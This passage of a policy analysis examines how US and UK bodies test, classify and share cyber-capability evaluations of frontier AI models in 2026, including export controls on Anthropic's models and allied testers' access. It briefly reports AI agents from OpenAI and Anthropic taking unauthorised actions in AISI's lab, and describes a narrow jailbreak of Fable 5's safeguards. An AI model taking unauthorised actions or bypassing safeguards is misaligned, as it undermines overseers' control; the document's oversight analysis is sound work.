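CAISI published more assessments after June. It finished its report on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, five weeks after the reported halt. On 23 July, NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model. NIST's list of releases also includes a later item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in mid-August.

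These reports include cyber scores for American models as well as Chinese ones. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with three named American models on two public sets of tasks. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript code in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 16 possible steps, from triggering a crash to running code of the model's choosing, and the score is the share it achieves across all the flaws. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges.

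| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

For these tests, CAISI ran the three American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. It therefore published, during the halt, what special access had revealed about the hacking skills of American models, including one that Anthropic had at first kept from the general public. The Kimi K3 assessment was similarly detailed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and that neither it nor GLM-5.2 completed an attack on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so on 20.

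The last report on NIST's list devoted to an American model is the joint test of o1 from December 2024, a year and a half before the halt. In between, CAISI published assessments of models from DeepSeek, another Chinese company. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments in all, so most of its work was already unpublished when the instruction came. The halt took away CAISI's freedom to publish what it learned from OpenAI's or Anthropic's unreleased models, which it had seldom used in those eighteen months.

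The pause was supposed to last while officials implemented the order. They finished the framework in August, but NIST has announced neither an end to the pause nor a new policy. The pattern of releases fits a rule that allows reports on Chinese models and includes American models only for comparison, but it fits case-by-case approval by officials equally well. CAISI also continues to publish guidance on methods, including a draft released for comment in November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, and testers measure it by comparing people who have the system with people who do not. Other governments can use this guidance to improve their own tests if they have access to the models.

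### What Britain publishes and withholds

UK AISI publishes more about named models, including American ones such as Claude Mythos Preview. In its cyber tests of models with downloadable weights, it sorts short tasks into four levels of difficulty and separately tests whether a model can carry out a long attack on a simulated network. Its 2026 comparison of these models cited results from internal testing in 2025, which shows that it also runs tests that it does not publish at the time.

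Some British findings reach the public through the companies. Transformer points out that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable (documents in which a developer describes a model and its tests) list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. It suggests that AISI has been better at this work, and says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. But the cards are weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's testing, because developers choose what goes into them and could have fixed flaws that CAISI reported without crediting it.

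AISI does not appear to have a published rule for what it withholds. The decision may depend partly on its contract with the developer. No British measure resembles section 3 of the American order, which makes a whole category of cyber testing secret in advance. AISI can therefore publish more, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has withheld a finding because it was dangerous, because a company objected or because nobody had written it up.

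### Is the secrecy justified?

The main argument for secrecy is that a test report can help attackers. Criminals could learn from a detailed report on a model's hacking skills which model to use, what to ask it and where it tends to fail. The test tasks may be sensitive too. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, opposes much of the order but accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Secret tests, such as AISI's private tasks, also stay useful for longer because developers cannot train their models on them.

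These arguments support hiding the tasks more than hiding the scores. Knowing that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench would not enable a reader to attack a browser. CAISI released that score during the halt, so the officials responsible either thought it was harmless or did not check. Biology is harder because a published correct answer could help someone make a weapon. Even there, testers could report how a model's accuracy compares with that of human experts without publishing any questions, as the US AI Safety Institute did in 2024.

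The case for hiding scores is stronger before a model is released. Announcing that an unreleased model is far better at attacks than anything on the market would tell foreign intelligence services what to steal. This reason weakens once the company releases the model and anyone can try it, but the order has no provision for publishing the results then.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the halt on grounds of competition. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains his letter of 30 June to Cairncross and Kratsios. He argued that private testing organisations and developers build on CAISI's published work, and that its reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose its role, but asked that the two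 bodies work together and that CAISI be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". Seventeen days after the letter, CAISI published its first report on a Chinese model since the halt. This met part of his request, though the letter may not have prompted it. His argument that testers and developers build on CAISI's work applies equally to tests of American models, but nothing has changed publicly for those tests.

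Hickok's objection is about accountability. The order does not provide for unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Researchers, journalists and smaller companies cannot find out where the threshold lies or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Many security staff at American infrastructure companies will not know either, though they must defend against the attacks in question. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where the government publishes at least some criteria and leaves records that courts and outside experts can review. The comparison is fair on the criteria, but a drug regulator does not usually have to worry that its test methods will help an enemy. Members of Congress can also ask for classified briefings, so the order makes oversight harder but not impossible.

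The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts that the benchmark should stay classified but raises the question of who would notice a mistake in it. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no independent expert can catch errors. Similar tests in the joint exercises of 2024 contained errors, which were found because other people could see the code or the full report.

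The federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in research centres that the government funds but does not run directly, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners that are based on what an organisation does.

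This would probably catch technical mistakes, though it would take some time. The assessors would be independent of the developers but less so of the NSA, which belongs to the department that would appoint them and already pays for much of their work. They would also report inside the classified system. The proposal could make the American results more reliable but no more available, and only the criteria for trusted partners would become public.

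## How does secrecy stop a result from being used abroad?

American officials may share most secret test results with other governments, but they need permission at several points, and the most useful details are often the hardest to share. Suppose the NSA has written a report on the hacking skills of an unreleased American model, using the classified test that Trump ordered in June 2026. An allied country's digital ministry wants to read the report because it must decide whether to order emergency security checks at hospitals. The report and the ministry are invented, but the rules below are real.

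### Clearance and need to know

President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the basic rules. An official may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it falls into one of eight categories and the official can describe the damage that a leak would do to national security. One category covers the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that relate to national security, so a report on a model's hacking skills would probably qualify. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the collection reveals something new, so a report that only gathered a model's scores on public test sets could be classified.

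A person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know the information to read the report. Anyone who sends it outside the executive branch must also ensure that the recipient protects it as well as the US government would. An ally's signals intelligence agency has cleared staff and secure computers, but a ministry that writes AI policy may have few of either. The engineers it would normally ask for advice may work at a university and lack clearances.

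Under the order, one US agency may pass another agency's classified report to a third without asking the agency that wrote it, unless that agency has marked the report as needing its permission. But an agency may give the report to a foreign government only with the writing agency's consent or with authority from a law, the president or the rules on classified information.

Officials must also set a date or event that will end the secrecy. The default is ten years, and they can extend it to 25. Ten years is far too long for a ministry that has to decide about a current model. But the NSA could choose the model's launch as the event and make its report public that day. Nothing published so far shows that it does this.

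### Release markings and originator control

American intelligence agencies, including the NSA, mark their reports to show which countries may see them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees these agencies, sets the rules. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* describes four markings:

- **NOFORN:** No foreign government may receive the information in any form unless the agency that produced it agrees.
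- **REL TO, with a list of countries:** The listed countries may have the information. Any other country needs the producing agency's consent.
- **DISPLAY ONLY, with a list of countries:** Officials may show the information to the listed countries but may not leave a copy, and nobody may reuse it in other documents.
- **RELIDO:** The producing agency leaves the decision to a specialist in foreign disclosure.

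*Marking Classified Information*, a training guide, shows a sample document marked "SECRET//REL USA, GBR". US officials may share that document with Britain, but Japan would have to ask for it. The strictest marking on any part of a document applies to the whole document. If the NSA marked one paragraph about its test methods NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals), officials would have to prepare a separate version before they could send the rest to Britain.

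ODNI's rules apply only to intelligence and related information, and it is not clear that a test of a commercial AI model counts as either. If it does not, Executive Order 13526 still applies, and an agency needs consent or some other authority to send a report of the test abroad.

Even if our ministry's country is on the list, the NSA can still control how the ministry shares and uses the report. Under separate ODNI guidance, also titled *Application of Dissemination Controls*, recipients of a report marked for originator control need advance permission to pass it on or to take "investigative, operational, or legal action" based on it. Agencies are supposed to apply the marking case by case, and cybersecurity vulnerability assessments can qualify.

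With such conditions on the report, the ministry could read it but do very little with it. It could not tell the hospitals why they had to carry out checks. If it banned the model from government computers and the developer sued, it could not show the court its evidence. In April 2026, Australia's ASD could cite AISI's findings on Claude Mythos Preview in public advice because AISI had published them. ASD would have needed permission to cite an originator-controlled report in the same way.

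When another American agency asks to pass on such a report, the agency that produced it must review the request within three days and normally decide within seven, or within 24 hours if the matter is urgent. It must justify a refusal in writing, and the requesting agency can appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. The guidance sets no deadlines for requests from a foreign ministry and gives the ministry no right of appeal.

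These rules can also restrict results that an ally sends to the United States. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can classify information from foreign governments, and leaking it is presumed to damage national security. The United States must give it at least as much protection as the supplying government requires. If AISI sent CAISI a confidential finding about an American model, CAISI could not simply include it in a public report.

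### Nuclear weapons information

A president can change an executive order, but the rules on nuclear information are in the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1954. The act puts this information in a special legal category. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines the category as all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy, except information the government has removed from the category.

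The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* bars the exchange of Restricted Data with other nations except for purposes that Congress has approved. The Code's section on international cooperation lists these purposes, which include civilian reactors, defence planning and treaty verification, but not testing AI models. A clause on assessing the capabilities of potential enemies might cover such testing if the worry was that a hostile state would use the model, but it allows sharing only with countries that contribute substantially to mutual defence.

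The conditions are stricter still for exchanging information about atomic weapons themselves. The other country must already have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and the exchange must be necessary to improve its ability to design, develop or build them. Even Britain, which has nuclear weapons, might struggle to show that it needs the results of a chatbot test for that purpose. The president must also decide that the exchange would promote American security without unreasonable risk, and the two countries need a formal cooperation agreement.

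Our ministry would therefore find it almost impossible to obtain a transcript showing which of a model's answers about weapon design were correct. But a general verdict might contain no Restricted Data. The National Nuclear Security Administration already gives Anthropic high-level metrics from its nuclear-risk tests of the company's models, so it could perhaps give an ally something similar.

### What a summary leaves out

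Officials can avoid many of these barriers by writing a less secret summary. Executive Order 13526 directs them to do this whenever practicable, or to put the secret material in a separate addendum. Intelligence agencies call such a summary a tearline. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires a tearline to give the substance of the original report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or other operational details. The tearline's facts and judgments must be consistent with the original, so the NSA could not write "no serious capability" if its testers had been unsure. Agencies generally answer routine requests for a tearline within seven days. The requesting agency may suggest wording, but the producing agency must approve it.

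A summary that leaves out sources and methods works well for much ordinary intelligence. If a ministry learns that a gang plans to attack a port on Tuesday, it can act without knowing who overheard the plan. But readers of an AI test result need to know the method to interpret it. "The model failed" could mean that the model lacks the skill, that the tasks were too hard, or that the testers gave up early. The NSA could decide that the number of attempts is not sensitive and include it in the summary, but ODNI does not require it to do so.

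For some reports of threats inside the United States, ODNI requires the tearline to indicate how credible the source is, with labels such as "undetermined" or "potentially credible". An estimate of how often a test misses a real capability would be just as useful to someone reading an AI test result, but the directive doesn't require one.

Foreign governments may not even learn whether a model was approved. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the US administration had rejected or pulled back several models and kept this largely hidden. A ministry abroad may be unable to tell a launch that the NSA has blocked from one that the company has delayed for commercial reasons.

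### What a recipient needs in order to judge a result

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist for reports on dangerous-capability evaluations. The researchers, from several AI evaluation and policy groups, consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote it for chemical and biological tests but thought it would be fairly easy to extend to cyber tests. The table compares the main items a foreign government needs, most of which are on the checklist, with AISI's April 2026 public evaluation of Mythos Preview.

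| What the recipient needs | Why it matters | What UK AISI published |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Later versions may be more capable | The model's name and the date Anthropic announced it, but no version number |
| Tasks | They determine what the result covers | Short challenges, and a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person about 20 hours |
| Elicitation | Too little effort understates a model's ability | Explicit instructions to attack, network access and a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) |
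| Number of attempts | A few attempts leave a lot of uncertainty | Ten attempts at the 32-step attack, three of them complete |
| Threshold | It turns a score into a decision | None |
| Error rates | They show how often the test misses a capability or gives a false alarm | None, though a chart shows how much the attempts varied |

The report is usable even without a threshold or error rates. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, so a ministry can see how large the advance was. AISI also explained that the simulated network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alert. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once given access to the network, but it could not say whether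 the model could attack well-defended ones.

A second simulation, Cooling Tower, shows how a true summary can mislead. It represents an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview did not complete the simulation. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A tearline reading only "the model failed the industrial test" would be accurate, but a minister could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

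The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model completes an attack in three of ten attempts, its success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The model might succeed only occasionally, or more often than not. A reader who saw only "30%" would think the figure much more precise than it is.

UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. The difference from the earlier version's result could be due to chance, because the interval for six in ten is about 26% to 88% and overlaps heavily with the earlier one. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. UK AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates. If a secret summary gave only the name "Mythos Preview", a foreign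 reader would not know which version the testers had used.

Readers cannot fill such gaps by assuming that the testers followed a standard method. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* added that common ways of reporting scores may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. In July, the network of institutes, now called NAAIMES, made some progress by publishing guidance on how to design automated tests, experiment with elicitation and track the results (NAAIMES, 2026). The NSA's summaries could be shorter if it followed this guidance and said so, but outsiders do not know whether it follows the guidance.

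### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Our ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can attack a company network from start to finish without human help. It will order the emergency checks at hospitals if it thinks the chance is above 10%. In its summary, the NSA reports the result as "not found". The ministry also knows that the test wrongly reports the capability in 5% of models that lack it.

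The missing number is the detection rate, the share of models with the capability in which the test finds it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the model has the capability despite the verdict:

chance after "not found" = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Here p is the ministry's starting estimate, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With a detection rate of 90%, the result is:

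(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695 ≈ 4%

With a detection rate of 50%, it is:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.15 / 0.815 ≈ 18%

If 300 of 1,000 such models have the capability, the better test misses 30 of them and correctly clears 665 of the other 700, so 30 of the 695 models with a "not found" verdict are dangerous. The weaker test misses 150, so 150 of the 815 models with that verdict are dangerous.

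The ministry should therefore order the checks if the test's detection rate was below about 75%, and leave the hospitals alone if it was higher. If the ministry cannot see the method and thinks rates of 90% and 50% are equally likely, its estimate is about 12%, just above its limit. It would then order checks that might be unnecessary, because the summary left out the detection rate.

Detection rates can easily differ this much. Suppose a model completes an attack in 30% of its attempts, as Mythos Preview did in AISI's first test, and each attempt is independent. Testers who try once will miss the capability 70% of the time, compared with 34% for three attempts and about 3% for ten. The computing budget matters too, since AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token limit. Testers rarely know their exact detection rate, but a reader who knows the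 number of attempts and the budget can still tell a thorough test from a quick one.

A verdict of "found" is easier to act on, even without details of the method. In the same example, it raises the chance to 89% with the better test and 81% with the weaker one, so the ministry would order the checks either way. Even if false alarms occurred 30% of the time, the chance would be over 40%. Secrecy about methods therefore reduces the usefulness of reassuring results more than that of alarming ones.

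### When the verdict is enough

Governments have good reasons to keep some details from each other, and better reasons to keep them from the public, since published tasks can spoil a test or help an attacker. NIST also hides test data in its civilian work. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data they have not seen.

McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details are too dangerous to publish. They recommend that a developer leave these out, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. Governments could adapt this idea by having the NSA show its full method to cleared staff at AISI, who would then tell other governments whether the test was sound. The NSA would have to agree, and the other governments would have to trust AISI's judgment.

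Most of the items in the table would help an attacker very little. AISI described its Mythos Preview tests in some detail without publishing instructions for an attack. The detection rate is more sensitive. If a hostile state learned that the NSA's test missed half of all dangerous models, it would know that a model the NSA had cleared might still be worth stealing. The NSA could reasonably share that figure only with a few allies, in confidence.

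A close ally may not need the figure, because testers who have worked with the Americans may already have a good idea of how thorough the tests are. The verdict alone may also be enough for a ministry that was less worried to begin with. If our ministry had started at 15% rather than 30%, even the weaker test would have brought its estimate down to about 8%, below its limit. Some precautions also cost so little that the test method hardly matters. For example, advising hospitals to install security updates makes sense whether the chance of a dangerous model is 4% or 18%.

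An ally can check an American result by testing the model itself, but it cannot count on getting access. In September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AISI, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The next month, the US administration dropped its request that developers keep new models from AISI before launch, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

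Countries with weaker ties to Washington have less information. A country that has never tested models with the Americans cannot estimate the detection rate from experience, and it is less likely to appear on a release list. Unless it has a treaty or another special arrangement, it will probably have to rely on whatever AISI and other testers publish. Hickok expects that hardly any other country would accept the NSA's judgment about which AI systems are fit for that country to use, though a government with no other information might still prefer an NSA verdict to none.

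## When has Washington kept allied testers from American models?

Other governments could use AISI's findings on Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic had let AISI test the model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing in April, and released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The US government has since restricted foreign access to new American models twice. In June, it used export-control law to bar all foreigners from two Anthropic models for 18 days. In September, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The White House dropped the request in October.

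Some headlines call both episodes bans, but only the June order had the force of law.

| Date in 2026 | What the US government did | Legal force | Position of foreign testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence to give any foreigner Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Binding on Anthropic | No access without a licence |
| 26 June | Exempted listed US organisations, for Mythos 5 only | Binding on Anthropic | No change |
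| Late June | Asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to approved partners first | Request | AISI tested the model |
| 30 June | Withdrew the licence requirement | Ended the June order | Anthropic could lawfully share both models again |
| July | Reportedly began approving companies' lists of early users | Voluntary, according to the White House | Access to the strongest models depended partly on US officials |
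| By 24 September | Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them | Request | AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release |
| By 11 October | Dropped the September request | None needed | Developers could share models with AISI before launch |

### The export order of 12 June

Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 is a version of Fable 5 without some of the safeguards. Fable 5 passes questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). Anthropic had planned to offer Mythos 5 only to invited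 organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing security flaws.

The order took the form of an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item or customer. American exporters normally check published rules to see whether they need a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department uses such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters often come before a wider public rule. The department does not publish them, so outsiders usually learn about one from the company or the press.

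This letter covered far more people than usual. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to give the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil as an export (a "deemed export"). Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the order also applied to foreign governments. Neither account mentions an exception for allied testers.

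Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not screen its users by nationality at such short notice. Its other models stayed available.

### Did the department have the power to do this?

The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

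Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable 5's customers never receive the weights; they send requests over the internet and get answers back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought the department lacked it.

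The military-intelligence justification is a poor fit for a worldwide order because the regulation is tied to particular countries, while the letter applied to British and Canadian users as well as Chinese ones. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

Allied institutes are also foreign persons, so if the department's reading of the law is right, it can stop any of them from testing an American model, even over the internet, by sending the developer a private letter. The department later withdrew the letter in this dispute, but that did not settle the legal question.

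### What worried the government

The immediate worry was a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised it with senior officials. A jailbreak of Fable 5 might give any member of the public hacking help close to what Mythos 5 offered to a few vetted organisations.

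Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the order, arguing that it hampered people who find and repair flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in its own account, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check either side's claims.

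Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says that officials also objected that Anthropic had already shared Mythos with partners they thought too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

AISI had helped test the safeguards in dispute. Anthropic said that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff had attacked them for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of dangerous requests. By Anthropic's account, a company's warning about a narrow jailbreak led to a worldwide order despite this testing. Both findings can be true, because safeguards can resist every universal attack and still fail against a narrow one. The officials seem to have set a stricter standard than Anthropic did, and they did not publish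 it.

### What AISI lost and kept

On 16 June, a government minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both models before their launch. AISI therefore still had its findings after the order, and British officials had already used some of them. The minister said AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre had advised companies and regulators on what to do about the new risks, particularly those from Mythos. In most cases, basic security measures would make such models less effective.

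AISI could no longer continue testing. During those weeks, Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department over how to deal with the jailbreak. If the company changed its safeguards, it would need a licence to give AISI the new version to attack. American agencies could test it without a licence, so for a time only they could check whether a fix worked.

The order probably did not affect AISI's access to the older Mythos Preview. Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that several companies told Bloomberg they still had a preview version, and Outlook Business names Cisco and the security firm Dragos among them. AISI could therefore have kept studying the model it described in April, though findings about an older version are a poor guide to a newer one.

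Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, and his staff spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for a national exemption that would restore British access. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of this. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, US officials indicated they were more likely to lift the order for the whole world than for one country. They lifted it worldwide two weeks later.

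In these accounts, Starmer was asking for access not only for AISI but for Britain as a whole, where hospitals, banks and researchers had been using Fable 5. A request limited to AISI would have been easier to grant, because it would have covered one government body that had already tested both models. It is not known whether British officials also made a narrower request in private.

### What the EU lost

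The European Union had less to lose because its access had barely begun. European Commission officials had travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate with Anthropic. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company would let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join Project Glasswing.

Accounts differ on whether ENISA had access before the order. PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban* says Anthropic gave ENISA access at the start of June. Outlook Business says ENISA had an invitation but could not get in after the order. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes a meeting between the two after the order to continue talks about access. ENISA therefore probably lost a place it had been promised rather than a test it was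 already running. Its role would also have differed from AISI's, because Glasswing members mainly use the model to find flaws in their own systems, while AISI tests the model itself and reports what it can do.

The Commission responded on 15 June that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). The following week, a senior EU policymaker discussed the order on a trip to Washington. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, said she had also raised it with the Trump administration. From June, the EU needed Washington's agreement in addition to Anthropic's.

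The EU has an advantage over Britain because its AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, was due to gain enforcement powers in August 2026. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said the Commission would then make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. But European law does not bind the US Commerce Department. If a US order forbade Anthropic to share a model that the AI Office demanded, the company would have to break one government's rules or try to withdraw the model from the European market.

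Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) said in early July that the EU would "presumably" regain its access after the order ended, which is weak evidence that it did. OpenAI had granted the Commission access to one of its new models before the June order, so the EU was not relying on Anthropic alone.

### A partial release, then a full one

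On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, this time to its chief compute officer, Tom Brown. He allowed the company to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. More than 100 American companies and government agencies could now use the model. He did not mention Fable 5, which stayed switched off.

The first letter had excluded people by nationality, but under the new one access depended mainly on a person's employer. A British engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, while a British tester at AISI could not, even though AISI had tested the model before its launch.

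On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. DW, citing Reuters, reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed to several commitments, including to detect and address security problems proactively. According to the letter of 26 June, Anthropic had already agreed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government to offer Mythos 5 to more organisations, including some abroad. Anthropic could now legally give Mythos 5 to a foreign agency, but in practice it was still consulting officials first.

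OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement without a legal order. In late June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI described the limit as a "short-term step". AISI still tested the model, and OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 lists vulnerabilities that AISI found, so a limit on who may use a model does not have to stop an ally from testing it.

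### Who approves the partner lists?

In July, CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the government was now deciding which organisations got early access to the strongest models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relays the story, says that Anthropic needed government approval for its list of Glasswing partners, as did OpenAI for its similar programme, Daybreak. Until then, the companies had chosen their partners themselves.

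The White House disputed this. An official said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful AI Models*. The official pointed to Executive Order 14409, whose early-access scheme is voluntary.

The two accounts can both be true, because a company that is legally free to choose its partners may still submit its list to officials who had shut down a competitor's best models with a private letter a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's later statements support CNBC's account, since the company continued to say it was coordinating wider access to its strongest models with the government. But neither CNBC nor the official published a rejected list, so it is unclear whether officials were turning organisations away or mostly agreeing to what the companies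 proposed.

For allied governments, approval of the lists could matter more than the June order. The order was public within hours, so foreign governments and security experts could object to it. But when officials remove an organisation from an unpublished list, even that organisation may never find out.

### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, limiting Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the company's announcement said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model, and that it was working with the government to include more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

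The news worried British officials, some of whom saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In the House of Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the report. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic and said AISI was still working closely with it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute had no access to the model.

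AISI still had access to some new American models. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same period. TNW also reports that in August AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, so the institute could still study both companies' systems closely that summer.

It was at first hard to tell who had decided to exclude AISI from testing Anthropic's model before launch. OpenAI had shared GPT-6 Astra with AISI, which suggested that the government had not told every developer to keep the institute out until launch. But Anthropic's announcement mentioned coordination with officials, which suggested that the decision was not Anthropic's alone. The request that became public later in September explains most of this difference. It asked developers to let the United States test first, which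 could leave time for AISI to test before some launches but not others.

### The request to test second

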